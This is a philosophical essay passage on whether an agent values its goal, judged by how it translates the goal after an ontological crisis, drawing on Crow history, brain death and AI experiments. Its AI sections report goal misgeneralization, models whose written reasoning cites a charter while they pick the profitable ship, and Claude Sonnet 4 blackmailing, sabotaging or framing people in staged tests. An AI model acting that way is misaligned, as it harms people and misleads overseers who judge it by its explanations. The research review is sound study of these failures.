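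Plenty Coups did find a successor to the old idea of courage. Shuvera's *The Chickadee Dream* describes a vision Plenty Coups had at age nine, in which a storm knocked down every tree in a forest except the one where a chickadee lived. The Crow respected the bird for listening and learning from others. The elders took the storm to mean a coming catastrophe, and concluded that the tribe might keep its lands by listening as the chickadee does. As chief, Plenty Coups led the Crow into farming and a wary alliance with the United States. He urged young people to go to university, and his delegations to Washington helped the tribe keep large territories.

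Lear thinks this was courage in a "thinner" sense that has no essential connection with battle. It consists in steadily pursuing what one takes to be good, while facing the facts and accepting that one may be wrong about what the good is. On his account, Plenty Coups was sustained by radical hope, which is hope for a good that one does not yet have the concepts to understand. The dream gave him grounds for thinking that there was a new courage to find, and a figure the Crow already honoured to represent it, but didn't define that courage. He could not have followed an existing rule because, as Lear writes in a passage quoted in Popova's *Radical Hope* (2016), cultures don't tend to train their young to endure the culture's breakdown.

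If Lear is right about the coup stick, the delegations also resembled the warriors in making outsiders recognize a boundary of Crow land. The new form of courage then served part of the purpose of the old one, which gives the second premise some support.

But the Sioux chief Sitting Bull thought it dishonourable to cooperate with the government. Lear declines to say whether he or Plenty Coups was right, while Taylor thinks Lear's account favours Plenty Coups as the one who saw the situation more clearly. Sitting Bull surely understood the point of courage too, so people who grasp the point of a value can still extend it in different ways. Taylor also wonders whether radical hope can last without faith in something, such as God or human resilience. The Crow believed that God protected them, so their hope may have depended largely on a belief that survived the crisis.

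In Notre Dame's *Radical Hope Retrospective*, Lear describes the book as an exercise in working out what Plenty Coups might have meant if he was trying to say something true. Lear does not claim to know what the chief meant, so the case is better evidence that a person could carry a value across such a change than that Plenty Coups did so in the way Lear describes.

According to the interview, about a century after the move to the reservation, Nina Sanders became the first Crow curator of an exhibition at the Field Museum in Chicago, after a year of struggle over how to present her people's history. A tribal leader told her publicly that she had counted coups that day. Lear believes Plenty Coups could never have imagined this use of the phrase, but would have understood it if he had lived to see it. An observer who visited the reservation in 1900, before the phrase was used this way, would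 have recorded a failure to translate.

### When a heartbeat was no longer enough

Doctors faced a smaller crisis over the concept of death. In *A Definition of Irreversible Coma* (1968), Henry Beecher's committee at Harvard Medical School explained that the heartbeat had once been an accurate enough sign of life. When the heart and breathing stopped, the brain died within minutes, so nobody had to decide which of them mattered. Mechanical ventilators then kept some patients' hearts beating after their brains had permanently stopped working.

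The committee proposed irreversible coma as a new criterion for death. The patient had to be completely unresponsive, with no reflexes and no movement, and make no effort to breathe during three minutes off the ventilator. A flat recording of the brain's electrical activity would confirm the diagnosis. Doctors had to repeat all the tests at least 24 hours later and rule out hypothermia and sedative drugs, which can produce the same signs.

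These tests address the factual question of whether the patient will ever wake up. The Harvard bioethicist Robert Truog, interviewed in the Harvard Gazette's *Death is universal, but sometimes murky* (2018), says no correctly diagnosed patient has ever had any neurological recovery. But he thinks nobody has convincingly shown that someone who will never wake is therefore dead, and he regards that step as more of a moral judgment than a biological fact.

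That made people uncomfortable, and in 1981 a presidential commission looked for a biological justification. The neurologist James Bernat argued that the brain integrates the body, so without it the heart always stops within days. Truog thinks this was probably true at the time, but it is false now. Jahi McMath, a California girl, grew and went through puberty during nearly five years on life support after doctors diagnosed brain death. Truog still defends the criterion because it lets families accept that the person is never coming back and begin to mourn, and because it allows organ donation.

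So the new criterion was partly discovered and partly chosen. Doctors discovered that the old signs of death could occur separately and learned which patients would not recover, and then people chose which sign to use. *A change of heart and a change of mind?*, a historical study of the committee's files, also rejects the idea that technology dictated the features that define brain death, because researchers disputed and negotiated many of them through the 1960s.

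Beecher's committee gave two reasons for a new definition of death. One was the burden on these patients, their families and hospitals short of beds, and the other was that obsolete criteria could cause controversy over obtaining organs for transplants. Mourning is closely connected with why people distinguish the living from the dead, but a shortage of organs looks more like an improper incentive to draw the line where it is convenient. The committee seems to have seen this danger, since it advised that doctors involved in a later transplant should not declare the donor dead.

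These doctors certainly cared about life and death, but their motives for the translation were mixed, and its later defenders justified it for years with a theory that turned out to be false. The doctors would have failed a test that required them to derive the translation cleanly from the purpose of the concept.

### Surviving by having many values

Gillis (2016), in *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises*, argues that people survive such changes because their values are plural and loosely held. On his account, a person drinking coffee in the morning weighs things differently from the same person out walking in the evening, so no single utility function applies all day. People also simulate other people's points of view. When a disturbing discovery arrives, all these versions work on it separately. Some flounder, others find a way to continue, and the results merge into a somewhat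 different person.

Gillis concludes that a mind capable of pioneering science must be open to changes in its values. A paperclip maximizer too rigid to give up paperclips could not carry out the kind of inquiry that causes ontological crises. It would therefore make no unexpected discoveries, and people could stop it.

His account of how people cope is plausible, though he offers no experiments to support it. The conclusion about maximizers doesn't follow. AIXI, for example, can replace any hypothesis about the world without changing its goal. An agent might also use new physics to make predictions and keep scoring the results in its old categories, as Wei Dai thinks people do.

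The Crow are a difficult case for Gillis too. Taylor points out that a violinist who lost classical music could still be a parent or belong to a church, whereas among the Crow even being a father meant handing on the skills of a warrior. By Gillis's argument the Crow should have been unusually fragile, and in one sense they were, since a Crow woman said she was trying to live a life she did not understand. But they recovered. They may have had as a group the variety that Gillis looks for within one mind, because Plenty Coups took his dream to the elders instead of interpreting it alone, and they made it a shared responsibility.

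If Gillis is right about people, they may survive ontological crises because they have no single standpoint. That is awkward for the third premise, and especially for Street's account of valuing, on which reasons depend on the standpoint an agent already has. Surviving a crisis doesn't show that a person deliberated. They did if their outlooks counted as considerations for and against one another, as the Raiffas' objectives did. But one outlook may simply have outlasted the others, without anyone judging it the best successor to the old goal.

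A maximizer might also fail because it has only one value. A man who lived entirely for war might find nothing worth doing in peacetime, while a comrade who never much cared for fighting might adapt within a week. The first man's failure would be a sign of how much he valued war.

### Refusing to translate

An agent might also decline to translate. A participant in another online discussion suggested permanently anchoring an agent to its first ontology, so that it could build any models it liked but assign value only using its original concepts. The participant said this seemed to be what people do.

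An anchored agent still needs a way to tell which of its old categories a new thing belongs to. One of Wei Dai's readers proposed using the process that already produces the agent's everyday picture of the world, and applying the old values to that picture. This is de Blanc's composed rule U∘φ, with the agent's own habits of recognition as φ. It works well for familiar things, but someone who recognizes people by face and voice might mistake a good enough recording for a person.

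Someone may refuse a new definition out of fidelity to what they value. Jahi McMath's family contested the diagnosis of brain death for nearly five years, and Truog's view that brain death isn't necessarily biological death suggests that they had a serious reason. A heart monitor would also have kept registering signs of life, but only because that is what it detects. The 1958 case of *Smith v. Smith*, which Beecher's committee discussed, is harder to classify. The Arkansas Supreme Court refused to consider medical evidence that a woman who spent 17 days in a coma had died in the car accident that killed her husband, and declared that someone who is breathing is not dead. That looks rigid, although the committee pointed out that courts treat some facts as settled partly to keep out paid experts with dubious theories.

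A case in which the old category still applies but has lost its point can distinguish fidelity from rigidity. Lear says that on the reservation, the movements that once made up a brave act of counting coups would be a rather pathetic expression of nostalgia. A warrior faithful to the old life would see this and put his coup stick away, as Plenty Coups did when he buried his in the grave of the unknown soldier. A maximizer whose utility function counted sticks planted in front of rivals would keep planting them, and might pay people to pose as rivals.

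It also matters whether the agent can consider the alternative. Sitting Bull knew what cooperation offered and rejected it as dishonourable. Yudkowsky's diamond-making agent sticks to atoms because it can't represent anything else, so it isn't rejecting an alternative. If an agent understood the new ontology and acknowledged what it would lose by refusing to translate its goal, but still refused for a reason connected with that goal, it would show much the same understanding as an agent that translated well.

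### What an observer can conclude from a failure

The previous calculations used invented pass rates of 90 per cent for valuers and 10 per cent for mechanical agents. With those rates, an observer who starts with even odds and sees a failure should lower the probability of valuing to 10 per cent. But the human cases suggest that valuers often fail, at least within the time an observer is likely to watch. If only 40 per cent of valuers pass and the rate for mechanical agents stays at 10 per cent, a pass still raises the probability from 50 to 80 per cent, but a failure lowers it only to 40.

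The kind of failure also matters. A crash like the coin robot's shows that the designer left something out, and is weak evidence about whether the agent values anything. Rigid refusal, in which the agent keeps scoring the old category after it has lost its point, is the strongest evidence against valuing that goal, though the agent may still value something else. Faithful refusal is evidence of valuing and should not count as a failure. An observer should also be slow to mark down an agent that stops acting because nothing seems worth doing any more, since many of the Crow stopped too, although a broken mechanism would do the same.

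## What have experiments on people and AI systems shown?

No published experiment appears to have put an AI system through an ontological crisis to find out whether it values its goal. De Blanc ran his algorithm on two corridors, but only to see whether the goal would carry over. Researchers have tested whether people and AI systems follow the purpose of a rule or task when its wording or their past experience leaves the answer open. This evidence is indirect because in most of these experiments the agent keeps its old categories and only the cases are new.

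### New shoes on a clean floor

Researchers including Struchiner, Hannikainen and Almeida have found that people go by both a rule's wording and its purpose when they decide whether someone has broken it. They studied cases like an apartment that bans shoes to keep the floor clean. A visitor in brand-new shoes breaks the wording of the rule but doesn't dirty the floor, while a barefoot visitor with filthy feet dirties the floor without breaking the wording. People's judgments of such cases make the dispute between Hart and Fuller measurable.

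*Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, 2025) extended this work to AI. Its 115 human participants each judged 16 cases involving four rules, about shoes indoors, dogs in a restaurant, vehicles in a park and shooting wild animals. For each rule, the cases covered every combination of breaking or respecting its wording and its purpose. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the person had broken the rule. Some saw cases already on the internet, and others saw new ones written for the study. The researchers also gave the same cases to GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro and Llama 3.2 90B, 240 times each. The new cases could not have been in the models' training data.

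Wording and purpose both affected the ratings given by people and by all four models. Among people, breaking the wording raised the rating by about 3.1 points in the old cases and 2.8 in the new ones. The researchers had not expected this difference, and all four models showed it too. Nobody had published it before, so the models could hardly have copied it.

Nunes and colleagues then tested four newer models, Qwen 3, Claude 4.5 Haiku, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash, with different instructions and with the rating scale reversed. The models' average ratings still followed people's closely, with a median correlation of about 0.91 and a minimum of 0.775. By then the new cases were also online, and these models may have seen them in training, so the check against memorization covers only the older models.

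Time pressure changes how people judge whether a rule was broken. In a 2023 experiment by Flanagan and colleagues, some participants had four seconds to answer and others had to wait 15 seconds. Violating the rule's wording made people about 48 percentage points more likely to say the rule was broken under time pressure, and 66 points more likely after the wait. Defeating the rule's purpose made that answer 39 points more likely under time pressure, but only 24 points after the wait. So people seem to grasp a rule's purpose quickly, and reflection can make them more literal. This counts somewhat against the idea that grasping a purpose takes long deliberation of the kind the Raiffas went through. More reasoning made no detectable difference in most of the AI models that Nunes and colleagues tested for this effect.

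Models also differ in how they read rules by default. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examined scenarios where a narrow and a broad reading of a rule lead to opposite verdicts. Most models tended towards the broad reading, but this varied by rule. Most gave a narrow reading to a rule about being ethical and avoiding harm, and a broad reading to one about minimizing existential risks to humanity. *Speaking of Language* (2026), a review of work on legal interpretation by AI, reports that leading models are less sensitive than small ones to how a question is phrased, but still sometimes give implausible answers when they have to say yes or no.

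A model that judges the shoe cases as people do is like the anthropologist among the Kumi. It can tell what a rule is for without having any stake in that purpose. We should therefore expect current models to translate many human goals sensibly whether or not they care about them. This brings the likelihood ratio between caring and merely understanding closer to one, so a sensible translation is weaker evidence that a model cares about the goal.

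### What a trained agent picks up

The CoinRun agent that ran to the right-hand wall shows what can happen when an agent has a goal of its own to extend. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the original experiment, in which the agent generally ignored the coin once the researchers had moved it. The agent still dodged enemies on its way to the wall, so it had kept its skills but was using them for the wrong goal. The researchers called this goal misgeneralization to distinguish it from cases in which an agent dies or gets stuck.

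Training left it underdetermined whether the agent's goal was to reach the coin or the wall, and the agent's inductive bias determined which one it pursued. Nothing suggests that the agent weighed the two goals against each other.

A small amount of extra information can remove the ambiguity. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with the coin placed at random in the rightmost fifth of each training level. The agent then went after the coin wherever it was, even in parts of the level where it had never seen one. Its designers had settled the choice between goals during training. The concept-extrapolation agent that Armstrong and colleagues built had to look for alternative goals in the new levels, and it turned back for a coin it had passed.

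Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), from Arcadia Impact and Resolution, created a similar ambiguity in language models in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. They had models choose which of five ships to send on a trading run. The researchers first trained some models on a large body of invented documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair-dealing rules, and others on invented documents about dispatchers who maximize profit. They then trained all the models on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit favoured the same ship.

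The examples left open which motive the models would follow, but when the researchers made the two motives conflict, the models' choices depended on the documents. The largest model, GLM-4.5-Air, followed the charter 90 per cent of the time if its documents were about the charter, and chose the profitable ship 92 per cent of the time if they were about profit. But replacing just 164 of the examples with ones that favoured the opposite motive cut these figures to 13 and 46 per cent.

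The 164 examples were a small share of the training data, but the other 8,028 contained no information about which motive was right, and all the examples that did pointed the other way. The result still shows how easily a model's motives can differ from what it says about them. In conversation, the charter-trained model endorsed the charter about as often after the 164 examples as without them. In a related experiment, a different model reasoned in writing before it chose. It sometimes quoted the charter word for word while narrowing down its options, then picked the profitable ship anyway. An observer who judged these models by their explanations would have overestimated how much the charter guided them.

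### Reasons, rules and examples

If understanding the point of a goal helps an agent extend it, then teaching a model the reasons for its behaviour should help it in situations its training did not cover. Several groups tested this in 2026, with mixed results.

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) gave the clearest demonstration that a stated reason can decide between translations of a goal. The team, from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, trained two copies of a small model on identical conversations in which the assistant preferred some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. One copy had first been trained on documents explaining that the assistant likes cheap and accessible things, and the other on documents explaining that it likes American things. After the cheese training, the first copy preferred affordable options in art, transport and fashion,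 while the second took more pro-American positions on politics and culture.

Anthropic also tested the idea on its Claude models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used staged scenarios in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 per cent of them. Training on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in similar scenarios reduced the rate only to 15 per cent. When the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the assistant advised users about their own dilemmas, worked just as well, even though the assistant in them never faced a temptation.

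However, this only worked when the advice was good. Claude had revised each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes the character the company wants Claude to have. Without that revision, the rate of misbehaviour went back up to 19 per cent.

Li and colleagues compared reasons with more detailed rules as well as with examples. They wrote three versions of a document containing the same five rules: one with only the rules, one that also explained the values behind them, and one with extra subrules that made it as long as the second. Both additions reduced misbehaviour, but the explanations did more to stop models from reinterpreting their own rules to excuse harmful acts. In one model, the rate of such excuses fell from 20 per cent to 2 per cent with explanations and 12 per cent with subrules. In another, it fell from 6 per cent to zero with explanations and 2 per cent with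 subrules. Detailed rules can therefore provide some of the benefit of reasons, as a defender of mechanical procedures would expect.

Other results count against the idea that reasons are what matter. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), of Anthropic and the research programme MATS, trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on five rules. One version of the training gave no reason for the rules, another said that the model's constitution required them, and a third derived four of them from the fifth, which was to be pro-American. The models behaved similarly across versions, even after further training that rewarded them for breaking the rules. But the reasons in the third version were peculiar. For example, the model was to avoid harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American AI, which has little to do with why people object to harm. Better reasons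 might have had a larger effect.

De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, asked whether the content of a reason matters at all. They trained a small model to put its answers to mathematics problems in a box, then asked it questions about other subjects. After training on examples alone, it boxed 10.3 per cent of its answers. When each training example began with a sentence saying that the assistant always boxes its answers, it boxed 94.5 per cent. When the sentence said only that the question came from a larger set of problems, it boxed 62.5 per cent, which the researchers could not explain. The sentence about boxing states a policy without saying what the policy is for. So at least some of the benefit that researchers attribute to reasons may come from something else about the training text.

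The shipping experiment also tested whether a model follows rules it has only read about. In one version, the examples demonstrated five of the charter's seven rules. Reading about the charter raised compliance with the other two from 19 to 53 per cent in GLM-4.5-Air, and from 26 to 37 per cent in a smaller model. Baines and colleagues caution that their methods may differ from those of the leading AI companies.

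Information about a goal's purpose often helps a model extend the goal, which supports the weaker version of the second premise. But none of these experiments shows that the model holds the reasons as its own. Someone else wrote the reasons and trained the model on them, much as Colthurst's designer would choose a robot's meta-preferences.

### One model, several sets of priorities

The test assumes that the agent has a goal to translate. *Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that a language model has a single set of priorities. The researchers, at Peking University, built 394 simulated environments and 4,335 tasks in which two values conflict, so that a model's actions show its priorities. They tested 14 models. They also gave four of them the same items as multiple-choice questions, and the priorities these models expressed in their answers differed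 strikingly from those they showed in action.

The software around a model can also affect which values it expresses. A model acts through a "harness", a program that gives it tools and manages its work over many steps. Dong and colleagues ran three models in four harnesses. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked conformity seventh among its values in one harness and second in another. In 74 per cent of comparisons, a model's score on a value varied by more than one point across the harnesses. Dong and colleagues conclude that changing the harness matters about as much as changing the model, because the average scores of different models were only 0.33 to 1.25 points apart. But these averages hide large differences on particular values. On respect for authority, for example, one model scored 2.09 and another 7.80.

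Some of the variation may come from the measurements. People also describe themselves as more generous than they turn out to be, yet we don't conclude from this that they have no values. A model with different priorities in different settings could be like Gillis's coffee drinker, who weighs things differently on his evening walk. But an observer can't attribute a change in a model's priorities to an ontological crisis if a new harness would have changed them as much. The observer has to treat the model and its harness together as the agent and, before changing its ontology, measure how much its priorities already vary.

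### A storehouse before winter

A more direct experiment could use an agent that manages a storehouse for an imaginary village. Its goal is to store as many "vennicks" as possible before winter, and its handbook defines a vennick as a sealed clay jar. Every vennick so far has also been round and blue and has contained living seed, which the villagers plant in spring.

The researchers would build two agents and give both of them documents that explain the planting. One agent would have a built-in rule that matches new objects to old ones by appearance, and the other would have to work out its own translation. Before going further, they would check that both agents make the same choices in thousands of ordinary cases and respond the same way to changes in price.

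They would then replace the agents' records. The new records would describe objects by their chemistry, the light they reflect and any biological activity inside them, with no entry for vennicks. Three new kinds of object would arrive, and the storehouse would have room for only one:

- sealed clay jars that are square and white and contain dead seed, which fit the handbook's wording;
- round blue glass jars of sand, which look most like the old vennicks;
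- cloth bags of living seed, which serve the purpose.

The agent needs three options because wording, appearance and purpose can't all give different answers to a yes-or-no question.

An agent might choose the bags by luck, or because of a bias towards living things. The researchers would therefore repeat the experiment, changing only what vennicks are for, as Li and colleagues did with cheese. In this version, the documents explain that the villagers hang vennicks on poles to guide boats into the harbour, so the blue glass jars are the right choice.

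| What guides the translation | Choice if vennicks are for planting | Choice if vennicks are for guiding boats |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Clay jars | Clay jars |
| Appearance | Blue glass jars | Blue glass jars |
| Purpose | Bags of seed | Blue glass jars |

Only an agent guided by purpose would choose differently in the two versions. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) is a precedent for this kind of test. It tests whether language models learn deeper values or only surface preferences.

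A language model might still choose correctly because it was trained on thousands of stories about villages and seed. To check for this, the researchers could write the cases after the model's training ended and choose some of the purposes at random, to include ones no storyteller would think of. They could also give the cases to people, and to a copy of the model that had been shown nothing about why the villagers want vennicks. If the copy chose the bags of seed just as often, the original's success would reflect its existing knowledge of people in general.

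The researchers could test whether an agent cares about the villagers' purpose or only understands it by making the right choice require a sacrifice. Baines and colleagues did something similar when they raised the price of the ship that the charter required. Their charter-trained model kept choosing that ship until the 164 conflicting examples made the model sensitive to price. In the storehouse, the bags of seed could cost more each time, or choosing them could imply that most of what the agent stored last winter was worthless. An agent that only understood the purpose should still answer correctly when asked what the villagers need, but it would have no reason of its own to make a sacrifice for it. An agent that cared should accept some loss, in more than one harness.

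Even then, designers could have trained the agent to ignore costs, or it might care about pleasing the researchers and not about the villagers. On Scheffler's account, someone would also have to find out whether the agent has emotions. A language model that already knows about jars, seed and chemistry would not go through a full ontological crisis when given the new records, because it would only be translating between two descriptions it could already use. A model trained from scratch on the old records would go through one, but it would probably know too little about villages to understand why anyone wants seed.
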